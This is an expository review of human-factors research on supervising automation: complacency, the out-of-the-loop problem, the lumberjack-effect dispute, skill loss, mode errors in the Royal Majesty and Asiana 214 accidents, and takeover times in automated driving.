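Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the 1993 experiment with 24 new participants and tracked their eyes. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004), they then worked out how often people should have looked at each task. To do this, they had people look at one display at fixed intervals, paced by a metronome, and measured how performance fell as the intervals grew. The best overall strategy was to look at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds, whether the automation was 87.5% or 56.25% reliable.

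The participants whose automation had constant, high reliability looked at the gauges less than everyone else and caught the fewest failures. Their checking got worse over the first three blocks but then improved, and by the eighth block it was comparable to that of the other groups. The infrequent checking and missed failures resemble complacency, but Bagheri and Jamieson argue that complacency should grow with long exposure to reliable automation, so the later improvement counts against that explanation.

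I wouldn't put much weight on their benchmark, though.

 

The benchmark uses the percentage of failures missed, so missing both failures in a high-reliability block counts as much as missing all seven in a low-reliability one. Each failure therefore weighs 3.5 times as much for the high-reliability group, which cancels out the rarity of failures there. The finding that reliability makes no difference to the best strategy follows largely from this scoring. Bagheri and Jamieson acknowledge that their model includes the downside of "looking for nothing" only indirectly. If the benchmark had counted every failure equally, the high-reliability group might have been right to look less.

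In the 1992 report, people using automation with constant low reliability did about as badly as those using automation with constant high reliability, which suggested that the unchanging reliability was the cause. In the replication, however, only the group with constant high reliability did worse than the rest, which fits the simpler idea that people neglect automation that seldom fails. Both experiments had only about six people on each reliability schedule, so neither explanation has strong support.

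### Eye movements during supervision

Researchers have also looked for signs that a supervisor is disengaging before anything goes wrong. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, tracked the eyes of 12 volunteers who supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. The volunteers watched an aircraft's altitude, speed, heading and flap position, which all fluctuated slightly. Now and then the autopilot made a larger change, and the volunteers had to judge whether it was in the same direction as the previous one. A change in a different direction was an autopilot error.

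The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart, and the researchers assumed people would disengage more during longer waits. They made short waits much more common than long ones so the next change would not become more likely as a wait went on. They studied declining alertness separately, using the time since the start of the session.

People responded more slowly after longer waits. The estimated difference in response time between the shortest and longest waits was only about a quarter of a second, and accuracy stayed at around 90%. After longer waits, people also moved their eyes less often and kept them still for longer just before a change. As the session went on, people blinked more often and for longer, but their responses did not get slower.

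The optimal-checking argument does not obviously explain the drop in scanning. If a change is about as likely after 80 seconds of waiting as after 10, people have no reason to look around less. Something like drifting attention seems a better explanation, although the researchers did not measure it directly. They also report excluding trials with no response, about 10% of the total, which are the trials a supervisor who has stopped paying attention would be most likely to produce.

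Eye movements are not yet a practical warning sign that a person will respond slowly. Ficarella and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the preceding few seconds of eye data whether a person's next response would be fast or slow. Its best accuracy was 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

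## The out-of-the-loop problem: causes, experiments and a dispute

The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who have been supervising automation are less able to notice when it fails and take over. They are usually compared with people who were doing the same task by hand when the trouble began. A complacent operator might miss the failure altogether. Another might see at once that a tank is overheating but take a long time to work out why, or know why but handle the valve clumsily.

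### Proposed causes

Researchers have proposed four main causes, and more than one can be at work in the same failure.

*Lapses of monitoring* happen when supervisors attend to other tasks or daydream. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, describe a simulator study in which Casner and Schooler asked pilots at set times what was on their minds. Pilots were more likely to be thinking about unrelated matters instead of planning the rest of the flight when the automation did more and they had no interaction with it. Gouraud and colleagues suspect a link between mind wandering and complacency, but say it is unclear which leads to the other.

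*Passive processing* means taking in information without having to use it. Someone who heats the tank by hand has to predict what each turn of the valve will do, and soon finds out whether they were right. A supervisor can read the same numbers without predicting anything, and so may understand less.

*Changed feedback* means the automation removes or hides cues. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, give the example of a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot adjusted the controls to compensate, so the pilots did not realise what was happening. When it stopped compensating, the plane fell thousands of feet before the pilots regained control.

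*Loss of skill* is the decay Bainbridge described, in which an expert who no longer practises starts to control the process like a novice.

These causes need different remedies. A camera that detects wandering eyes might help a supervisor who is daydreaming but not one who is out of practice. Measuring how long people take to recover from a failure does not show which cause is responsible.

### Situation awareness

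Many researchers explain the problem through *situation awareness*, which the engineer Mica Endsley divides into three levels:

- Perception is noticing the relevant facts, such as a thermometer that reads 84 degrees.
- Comprehension is understanding what they mean. The tank is too hot although the controller has ordered the steam valve shut, so the valve may be stuck.
- Projection is anticipating what comes next, such as the tank reaching 95 degrees within ten minutes.

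Each level depends on the ones before it. Researchers often measure them by freezing a simulation at random moments and asking people what is going on.

### Which loop?

Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, report the conclusions of a working group of human-factors specialists from Europe, North America and Japan. The members disagreed about what "the loop" was, but settled on definitions based on both whether the driver physically controls the car and whether the driver is monitoring the situation.

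| | Monitoring the situation | Not monitoring it |
|---|---|---|
| In physical control | In the loop | Out of the loop |
| Not in physical control | On the loop | Out of the loop |

To monitor, the driver has to both watch the road and understand how the situation will develop, including what the automation will do. Merat and colleagues also treat the categories as parts of a continuum, since a system can steer while still letting the driver feel forces through the wheel.

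By these definitions, a person who daydreams while driving an ordinary car is out of the loop, and an attentive supervisor of automation is not. Kaber and Endsley instead consider people out of the loop once they no longer have direct, real-time control, so every supervisor of automation is out of the loop by their definition.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace the confusion to two different loops, a control loop and an information loop. People mean the information loop when they ask a colleague to keep them in the loop, and being in it normally requires no action. The tank operator leaves the control loop when they switch on the controller, but may stay in the information loop for hours. Automation takes people out of the control loop by design, but researchers have to find out by experiment whether it also takes them out of the information loop.

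Merat and colleagues say that researchers can assume drivers are out of the loop if they respond worse to an impending collision than they would in manual driving. Under that measure, the claim that being out of the loop impairs responses would be true by definition. The claim is testable only if researchers also measure monitoring separately, for example by tracking drivers' eyes, which Merat and colleagues also want them to do.

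### The 1995 navigation experiment

Endsley and Kiris published the best-known experiment on the problem in 1995. Participants made route decisions in a car navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored knowledge to recommend a choice. The researchers compared five arrangements, in which the program

- played no part
- gave advice
- acted with the participant's consent
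- acted unless the participant vetoed its choice
- acted entirely by itself

The program then failed, and participants had to decide without it.

Participants who had worked with automation had lower situation awareness, and lower awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The size of this loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept. They could still report basic facts but understood less of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause. The pattern supports this conclusion, because people who had simply stopped looking should also have known fewer of the facts.

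The experiment does not show that poor awareness caused the delay. The automation might have lowered awareness and separately slowed decisions, for example because participants were no longer used to choosing for themselves. A short experiment also cannot measure how skills decay over months or years.

### Ten ways to divide a task

If keeping some control preserves awareness, designers might do better to automate tasks only partly. Endsley and Kaber tested this with 30 people in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Kaber and Endsley's 1997 paper appears to describe the same experiment.

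Coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. Participants received rewards for eliminating boxes and penalties for those that reached the centre. They could not eliminate every box, so they had to set priorities. The researchers split the task into four functions (monitoring the screen, generating strategies, selecting one and carrying it out) and assigned each to the person, the computer or both. This gave ten levels of automation, of which the table shows five.

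| Level | Generating strategies | Selecting one | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| 2, action support | Person | Person | Both |
| 3, batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| 8, automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 10, full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Each participant completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation handed over to manual control three times, for a minute each time. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times to ask about situation awareness.

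While the automation worked, participants dealt with the most boxes at Levels 2 and 3, where they did the planning and the computer helped carry it out. Performance was worse when the person and the computer generated strategies together than when either did so alone.

After a failure, participants recovered more slowly and dealt with fewer boxes if they had been working at Level 3 or Level 8, even though Level 3 was among the best arrangements in routine operation. At both levels, they had been lining up boxes for the computer to process later. Kaber and Endsley suggest that thinking about future boxes distracted them from what was happening at the time, including that the computer had stopped.

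The awareness results do not fit the 1995 explanation well. Only comprehension differed between levels, and it was better when the computer selected the strategy or helped select it. Level 8 therefore combined good comprehension with poor recovery. Kaber and Endsley attribute the better comprehension to participants having less to do and so more time to understand the screen.

This could still be consistent with the view that awareness matters. The researchers measured awareness and recovery in separate trials, and their questions covered the priority and status of the boxes. A participant might know all of that without realising that the computer had stopped. If so, a high awareness score does not guarantee a good takeover unless the questions cover what the person will need to know when the automation fails.

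The experiment also had six handovers in 20 minutes, which is very different from one failure a year. It is better evidence of how people resume a task they have just been supervising than of whether they would notice a rare fault.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) offers some further support for partial automation. In one arrangement, the computer found and identified targets while the pilot controlled weapon release. Participants responded faster to a monitoring task in this arrangement than under full automation.

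### The lumberjack effect

Some researchers claim more generally that as the degree of automation rises, people perform better and have less work while it functions, but perform worse when it fails. They call this the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, explain that the degree of automation is higher when a system does more of the work within a stage, such as analysing information, or when it also covers later stages, such as choosing an action. An alarm that names the fault has a higher degree of automation than one that only signals trouble, and a system that also recommends a response has a higher degree still.

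The main evidence for the effect is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, who combined 18 studies that varied the degree of automation. They found that higher degrees went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with worse performance after failures and lower situation awareness, according to the summary in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020).

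Even if the effect is real, a higher degree of automation can still be worthwhile. If it saves 2 units of loss per hour in routine work but makes each failure 500 units worse, it is a net benefit as long as the automation fails less than once every 250 hours. Designers may also be able to make failures less harmful. Slides published by NASA describe the same trade-off and add that transparency, which supports situation awareness, can reduce the problems.

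The first of two experiments by Manzey and colleagues shows that the different harms may not increase together. They had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Handling a fault meant identifying its cause, ordering the right repair and controlling the affected subsystem for the 60 seconds the repair took. One group did all of this by hand. The second group had an aid that diagnosed the fault, the third had one that also listed what to do, and the fourth had one that carried out the whole plan once the student approved it.

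The students did better and reported less workload with an aid. When they had to go back to working by hand, only those who had used the most automated aid had difficulty. However, the degree of automation made no difference to complacency or automation bias. Students were as likely to accept a diagnosis without checking it properly when the aid only named the fault as when it also fixed it.

Manzey and colleagues also describe a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues with the opposite result. People whose aid acted automatically unless they vetoed it coped better with a complete failure than people whose aid only gave recommendations, apparently because they spent more time checking its diagnoses. But the veto group had a fixed period in which to check, so time pressure differed between the groups. Strong practice effects also make the result hard to interpret.

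### Does the effect hold for professionals?

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, argue that the meta-analysis provides little evidence about real control rooms. Only four of its 18 studies used people other than students, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning extracted the results of these four studies and added one of their own, with licensed nuclear operators.

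The figures below are rank correlations between the degree of automation and each outcome. They run from −1 to 1, and positive values mean people did better, or were more aware, with more automation.

| Participants | Routine performance | Performance after returning to manual control | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel outside their expertise | −0.816 | No figure | 0 |
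| Active-duty military personnel | 0 | No figure | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | 1 | No figure | No figure |
| Licensed nuclear operators | 0 | No figure | 1 |

The lumberjack effect predicts negative awareness figures, but none of them is negative. The figures are crude, however, because they are based on ranking conditions by whether the differences between them were statistically significant. A zero may mean only that a study was too small to detect a difference. A 1 means the rankings agreed perfectly, which can happen even if the differences were modest.

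The table also has almost no data on failures, the controversial half of the claim. Only the study of air traffic controllers has a figure for returning to manual control.

Sarter and Schroeder's study of airline pilots has relevant evidence that the table leaves out. According to Manzey and colleagues, the pilots had to deal with ice on the aircraft. One aid showed where the ice was, and a more automated one also recommended what to do. Compared with having no aid, pilots did better with either aid when it was right and worse when it was wrong. Whether the aid was right or wrong made a larger difference with the more automated one. This fits the lumberjack effect, and the participants were professionals in a full-scope simulator. But accepting bad advice is a different problem from being unable to resume manual work, so the result supports only part of the claim.

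### The nuclear simulator study

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, set out to test the lumberjack effect with expert operators and realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator. They compared manual work with three degrees of automation, which, according to Wickens and colleagues, helped crews run test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation did not handle the failure significantly worse. They also scored higher on situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

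Wickens and colleagues, who include three of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, replied that the study was not a proper test. Their most important objection is that the failure was in a valve, which is part of the plant, while the aid that guided the crews through the procedures kept working. Lumberjack effects should appear when the aid itself disappears or gives wrong instructions. An aid that still works might well help people deal with a broken valve, and a more capable aid might help them more.

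This objection seems right about failures, but it leaves the other half of the claim in doubt. If the aid was working normally, the lumberjack model predicts that a higher degree of automation should have improved the crews' performance, and it apparently did not. The earlier table, which appears to include the same study, lists the result under routine performance. However, Wickens and colleagues quote a statement in the 2020 paper that it included no measure of routine performance.

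The two sides also disagree about what the awareness scores mean. Jamieson and Skraaning tested whether operators knew which measurements were important in a given plant state. Wickens and colleagues object that operators can answer this partly from general knowledge. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Bainbridge made a similar distinction between knowing how a plant works and knowing its current state. An out-of-the-loop operator is more likely to lack the second kind. The higher scores are therefore weak evidence that automation improved the crews' understanding of what was happening.

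Wickens and colleagues also point out that the study had only eight crews in each condition, which may be too few to detect a difference. Performance could have dropped seriously without producing a significant result. To show that any loss is small, the researchers would have to report how large a loss their data can rule out.

The last dispute is over the operators' own ratings. Operators rated out-of-the-loop problems as worse with more automation, and Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserved more weight. The ratings are a reason to investigate further, but measures of what operators knew and did are better evidence, because operators may simply have been repeating the common belief that automation makes these problems worse.

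The dispute is largely about what counts as a failure and as awareness. A better test would give licensed operators several degrees of automation and then have the automation itself fail, sometimes by stopping and sometimes by giving wrong instructions. It would also measure routine performance and ask operators both what the current values are and which ones matter. The lumberjack effect is a reasonable warning from the laboratory, but nobody can say how large it is among professionals until researchers run such studies with enough crews. Wickens and colleagues themselves call its application to complex workplaces an open question.

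Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that a single scale from less to more automation is useful at all, an objection that does not depend on the nuclear study. They cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had written rigid levels of automation into their policies. Pilots can switch on the features of an autopilot system independently, and the resulting combinations do not form a simple hierarchy. Several airlines dropped the levels and let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

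The box experiment supports this objection. Participants recovered worst at Levels 3 and 8, and at both levels people lined up work in advance. Someone who knew only each level's position on the scale would not have predicted that. To anticipate trouble at a takeover, a designer probably needs to know what the person was doing just before it and what they will have to do next.

### Evidence of skill loss

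None of these experiments lasted long enough for skills to decay. Research on people who have used automation at work for longer is scarcer and harder to interpret.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious problems with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures.

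This complicates Bainbridge's account, which emphasized the decay of physical skill. Steering skills may survive years of little practice better than navigation skills do. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation flew tended to do worse at the mental tasks, so people may retain these skills better if they follow along with the automation.

The study had no comparison group of similar pilots who had flown without automation. Casner and colleagues also had not tested the same pilots years earlier, so some of the pilots may never have been good at the tasks they found difficult. The link with wandering thoughts is only a correlation, and it may arise because pilots with weaker skills find it harder to stay engaged.

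*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four centres in Poland that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps, which are growths in the bowel. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. After the introduction, they used the AI for only some examinations. The researchers compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in examinations without AI before and after the system was introduced.

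In the three months before doctors began using AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the AI caused the whole drop, then in about one patient in 17, doctors missed an adenoma they would previously have found.

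That is far from certain, because the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI or go without it. The centres also became much busier, going from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Even with the AI switched on, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period. Since such systems usually raise detection rates in trials, something else may have changed, such as the mix of patients or the workload.

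Even if the decline was real, the doctors might have been just as able to recognise an adenoma but have searched less actively because they were used to the AI pointing polyps out. Three months is long enough to change a habit, but a short time in which to lose an ability built up over thousands of examinations. Researchers could test whether skill or habit had changed by showing the doctors recorded examinations, asking them to search as carefully as possible, and comparing their results with those of similar doctors who had never used the AI.

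## Knowing which mode is active and who is in control

Even an attentive, well-practised supervisor can do the wrong thing if they are mistaken about what the automation is doing. Most automated systems have several *modes*, settings that determine how the system behaves and responds to commands. Suppose the controller of the heated tank has two. In automatic mode it moves the steam valve to reach the target temperature, and in manual mode it leaves the valve to the operator. An operator who mistakes one mode for the other will therefore be wrong about who controls the valve.

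A *mode error* is an action that would be right in one mode, taken while the system is in another. The operator makes one by entering a lower target while the controller is in manual mode, where the target has no effect. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots' use of automation in the 1990s, pointed out that a mode error can also be a failure to act. An operator who wrongly thinks the controller is in automatic mode may watch the temperature rise without touching the valve.

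Sarter and Woods used the term *mode awareness* for a supervisor's ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next. In *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023) divide it into knowing how the modes work and knowing which one is active. An *automation surprise* occurs when people notice the automation doing something they did not expect. People can be wrong about the mode for a long time before this happens.

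Some mode changes follow a direct command, such as pressing a button marked "manual". Others are indirect, as when the controller switches to manual mode because its sensor failed, or as a side effect of the operator turning the valve by hand. Sarter and Woods argued that indirect changes are especially hard to follow. An operator who presses a button knows they did and has a reason to check the result. To follow an indirect change, an operator has to know what conditions cause it and notice when they arise, or happen to look at the right part of the display.

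The system may also keep behaving as before. If the valve is already in about the right position when the sensor fails, the temperature will stay near 80 degrees until something disturbs it. Systems also kept behaving as before in both of the following accidents, which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated.

### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. Its autopilot followed a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. About an hour into the voyage, the receiver lost its satellite signal because its antenna had become disconnected. It switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed.

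According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), wind and sea then pushed the ship steadily off course because the autopilot no longer corrected for them. The ship ran aground near Nantucket the next night, 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. The officers had been using false positions for more than 33 hours, longer than the 24 hours Lee and See give.

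When the receiver changed mode, it chirped for one second. From then on, its small screen showed "SOL", meaning it had no satellite solution, and "DR", for dead reckoning. The receiver could also trigger an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. The officers testified that they knew what the abbreviations meant but had not seen them, although they used the receiver's coordinates to plot the ship's position every hour.

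They believed that the positions came from satellites. They probably also expected to hear about any problem, because poor reception had usually set off a loud alarm. This alarm sounded when the GPS position was more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoned estimate. Once the GPS receiver was also dead reckoning from the same heading and speed readings, the two positions were almost identical, so the alarm did not sound even though both were wrong.

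The radar map therefore showed the ship on its track. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the manufacturer of the autopilot had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark. The manufacturer had expected a GPS receiver without satellite data to send blank positions or stop transmitting.

To correct their belief, the officers needed a source of information that did not depend on the GPS. They had several:

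- A second radio navigation system, Loran-C, gave the correct position when the ship ran aground. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems that afternoon and found them about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking them.
- The depth alarm could have warned them perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it at its harbour setting of 0 metres instead of the usual 3.
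- Lookouts reported red lights that ships in the correct lane do not normally see.

The hourly plots were useless as a check because they only copied the GPS positions onto a chart. The false position also affected how officers interpreted other evidence. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar when and where he expected one, and did not confirm which it was. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the one he expected. The next officer on watch never saw the following buoy but told the captain that he had, partly because he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

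### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit a seawall while landing at San Francisco, and three passengers died. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) explains how the crew lost automatic control of the aircraft's speed.

The aircraft was too high, so the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called flight level change to descend faster. But he had already set the target altitude to 3,000 feet, in case they had to abandon the landing, and the aircraft was below that height, so it began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which controls engine power, into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed.

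The table gives the main events after that, based on passages of the official report that Albright, who writes case studies for pilots, reproduces.

| Seconds after the change to HOLD | Event | Airspeed (knots) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Thrust levers reach idle | 165–169 |
| 42 | Aircraft passes 500 feet | 137, the target |
| 50 | Speed falls below the reference speed for landing | 132 |
| 58 | Approach lights show the aircraft far too low | 122 |
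| 70 | Monitoring pilot says "speed" and adds power | About 110 |

A display in front of each pilot showed HOLD in green, according to HindSight (2014), an aviation safety magazine. A ten-second annunciation marked the change, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's report on a talk by two of the investigators. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed it. The pilot flying had not called out that he had selected flight level change, and the monitoring pilot was busy with the flaps.

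The pilot flying believed that the autothrottle would resume controlling speed after he moved the levers, and that in any case it would keep the aircraft from getting too slow. He had some reason to think so. Informa Markets reports that instructors had shown him in a simulator how a disconnected autothrottle "wakes up" and adds power at low speed. However, an autothrottle that is still connected and in HOLD does not do this.

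For the first 42 seconds, the pilot could hardly have noticed his mistake from the aircraft's behaviour. The aircraft was descending and flying faster than the target speed, so an autothrottle controlling speed would probably have kept the engines near idle too. After that, the airspeed display was the clearest evidence that something was wrong. AIN (2014) quotes Boeing as saying that "numerous cues" alerted the crew to the falling speed and other problems. That is a reasonable point, but pilots who think the automation is controlling the speed have less reason to check it, especially when they are busy.

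The pilots also came close to restoring speed control by accident. Each had a flight director, a display that shows how to steer, and they switched one off and left the other on. If both had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have resumed controlling speed. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides on the accident, notes that the aircraft's operating and training manuals did not mention this behavior.

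The mode error's share of the blame is hard to determine. The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the crew's mishandling of the descent and lists the complexity of the automation as a contributing factor. Even after the pilots saw that they were low and slow, they delayed abandoning the landing. Each may have thought the other was responsible for that decision, which would be a control deficit. In ABC7 News' *NTSB releases final report on Asiana Airlines crash*, an investigator says only that an active autothrottle "might have prevented the accident" by adding power about 20 seconds before impact.

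The two crews needed different help. The Royal Majesty's officers knew what dead reckoning was but needed to notice that it was active. The Asiana pilot could have read the word HOLD and still expected the autothrottle to protect him. Telling people about such exceptions may not be enough. A ground instructor told investigators that he had warned the pilot's class about this one.

### Finding traps with state diagrams

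Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a method that could help designers find such traps before an accident. The analyst draws one state diagram of the machine and another of the machine as the user understands it. The analyst then runs both through the same events and looks for situations where the user expects one response and the machine gives another.

A simplified autothrottle with three modes shows how this works. The table describes the machine.

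| Actual mode | Pilot pulls levers to idle | Pilot disconnects it | Speed gets too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEED | Changes to HOLD | Changes to OFF | Adds power |
| HOLD | No change | Changes to OFF | Does nothing |
| OFF | No change | No change | Adds power and changes to SPEED |

Now suppose the pilot thinks there are only two modes.

| What the pilot thinks | Pilot pulls levers to idle | Pilot disconnects it | Speed gets too low |
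|---|---|---|---|
| "Controlling speed" | Changes to standing by | Changes to standing by | Adds power |
| "Standing by" | No change | No change | Adds power and resumes control |

Both diagrams start with the autothrottle controlling speed. If the pilot disconnects it, the autothrottle goes to OFF, but the pilot thinks it is standing by. When the speed gets too low, the autothrottle adds power, as the pilot expects. The pilot's understanding is incomplete, but nothing goes wrong.

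If the pilot instead pulls the levers to idle, the machine goes to HOLD. The pilot again thinks it is standing by, but this time it does nothing when the speed gets too low. Worse, in the pilot's diagram the autothrottle has now resumed control, while the machine is still in HOLD.

Users can safely treat two modes as one if the machine responds the same way in both, as far as their task is concerned. In this example, the designer could make HOLD add power at low speed, and the pilot's simple picture would then predict every response correctly. Otherwise, the pilot has to learn a third mode and the display has to distinguish it from the other two. If the display showed the same label for HOLD and OFF, training would not be enough, because the pilot could not tell from the label what the machine would do.

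The main weakness of the method is that the analyst has to know or guess what users believe. The analyst can draw the user's diagram from the manuals, so that anything the manuals leave out may show up as a mismatch. On the 777, such a diagram would have lacked the route back to speed control through the flight directors. Another weakness is that the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of settings. A system with 20 independent on-off settings has more than a million combinations, so a computer has to do the search.

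The officers on the Royal Majesty missed the mode change itself, so knowing how every mode works would not have been enough. An analyst can represent this by moving the machine to a new mode, leaving the user's diagram in the old one, and checking whether any later event would reveal the mistake. This check would have shown that the position alarm could not have revealed it.

### Better displays and their limits

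Monsaingeon and colleagues tested whether a richer display helps drivers of partly automated cars. In a simulator, 40 people supervised a car that steered and controlled its own speed. The automated steering stopped at sharp bends and where lane markings were missing, while speed control continued, and the steering later resumed by itself. Dense fog suspended both.

Half the drivers had a basic display that showed which functions were on. The other half also had

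- a cloud symbol that grew and turned from yellow to red as the system approached its limits, with a message about the cause and what to do
- different sounds for losing only the steering and for losing both functions
- a steering wheel that was stiffer while the automation was steering and vibrated when it stopped

The drivers came once a week for three weeks. The first and last sessions each included a half-hour drive with 20 events, four of which exceeded the system's limits.

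Monsaingeon and colleagues report that the richer display improved drivers' knowledge of the automation, although its benefits depended on the situation. It affected their driving less. After the automation stopped in fog, drivers with the richer display stayed about 0.3 metres from the centre of the lane, compared with 0.43 metres for the others. The groups did not differ significantly in bends or where lane markings were missing, or in the distance they kept from slow traffic.

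Practice seemed to help both groups. Where markings were missing, the average distance from the centre fell from 1.42 metres in the first session to 1.07 in the last. Some of this improvement may have come from getting used to the simulator.

The experiment cannot show which part of the richer display helped in fog. Drivers received a message to take back control, so they could have responded correctly without understanding the modes any better. They had also read about all four situations beforehand and encountered one every few minutes. A display can warn of an approaching limit only if the system can detect it in advance, which is possible for a sharp bend but was not for the Royal Majesty's antenna.

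Adding information can also draw attention away from something else. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixed-reality display for supervising inspection drones. When the operator takes manual control of a drone, the drone turns yellow on a miniature 3D scene and a flat map, and two other panels show its mode in text. An early version also zoomed in on the selected drone, rotated the view and followed the drone. This made taking control quicker, but pilots complained that they lost track of the rest of the mission, so the designers toned down these view changes.

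In an exploratory study with six experienced pilots, Xu and colleagues found that the display made changes in control mode clearer. The pilots could supervise five to ten drones while staying aware of the situation. With more drones, they mostly waited for alerts and reacted to them, even though the display showed every drone's mode.

Designers can instead remove modes, or warn about the danger itself. After the Asiana accident, the NTSB called for a simpler autoflight system and for a low-speed alert suited to landing, since the existing one was designed for cruising flight. Such an alert would work even if the pilots had misunderstood the mode. But people may come to depend on the alert and stop checking the speed themselves, as the Royal Majesty's officers did with their position alarm. The alert therefore has to work in situations where the automation is most likely to fail.

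## How long drivers need to take back control

A driver who knows the car is handing back control still needs time to start driving well. Estimates of that time range from about 2 to 40 seconds, largely because researchers stop timing at different points and put drivers under different amounts of pressure. At 130 km/h on a motorway, a car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds and 1.4 kilometres in 40.

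### Six kinds of transition

Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, sort transitions of control by who starts them, who has control afterwards, and whether they are optional or compulsory. A transition is optional if the driver prefers it, and compulsory if a rule demands it or if the driver or automation in control cannot continue. The scheme has six types rather than eight because Lu and colleagues assume that software only follows rules and so never starts an optional transition.

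| Who starts it | Who then has control | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Driver | Optional | Switching off cruise control on a quiet road |
| Driver | Driver | Compulsory | Noticing that the automation has failed without warning |
| Driver | Automation | Optional | Switching on cruise control |
| Driver | Automation | Compulsory | Feeling too ill to drive |
| Automation | Driver | Compulsory | The car reaches its limits and asks the driver to take over |
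| Automation | Automation | Compulsory | Emergency braking |

Lu and colleagues consider a transition riskier when the party that ends up in control didn't start it, because that party may be unprepared. A driver who takes control on their own initiative has usually been paying attention. But a driver who glances up from a phone, sees the car heading for a barrier and takes over is no better prepared than one who hears an alarm.

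The scheme describes what people do, unlike the SAE levels. Two people can use the same Level 3 feature on the same road, one watching the traffic and the other asleep. If both are asked to take over, the sleeper has to start monitoring the road as well as controlling the car.

Lu and colleagues classify only completed transitions, so the table omits takeover requests that the driver ignores, even though these most need a backup plan.

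Most experiments on takeovers involve the fifth row, in which the car warns the driver, so the times below mostly assume that the warning works. Much less is known about the second row. Lu and colleagues list as an open question how long drivers take to detect an automation failure. They cite a few studies in which drivers reacted more slowly to such failures when more of the driving was automated.

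### From the warning to normal driving

Suppose a driver is reading when the car asks them to take over because roadworks have closed the lane ahead. The driver has to

- notice the request
- look up at the road
- put their hands on the wheel and a foot near the pedals
- decide whether to brake, change lanes or both
- carry out the decision
- settle into normal control of speed and steering

These steps overlap. A driver can reach for the wheel while still looking for the roadworks, and can press the brake before deciding anything. "Takeover time" usually means the time until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button to switch off the automation. It therefore leaves out the settling and may end before the driver understands the situation.

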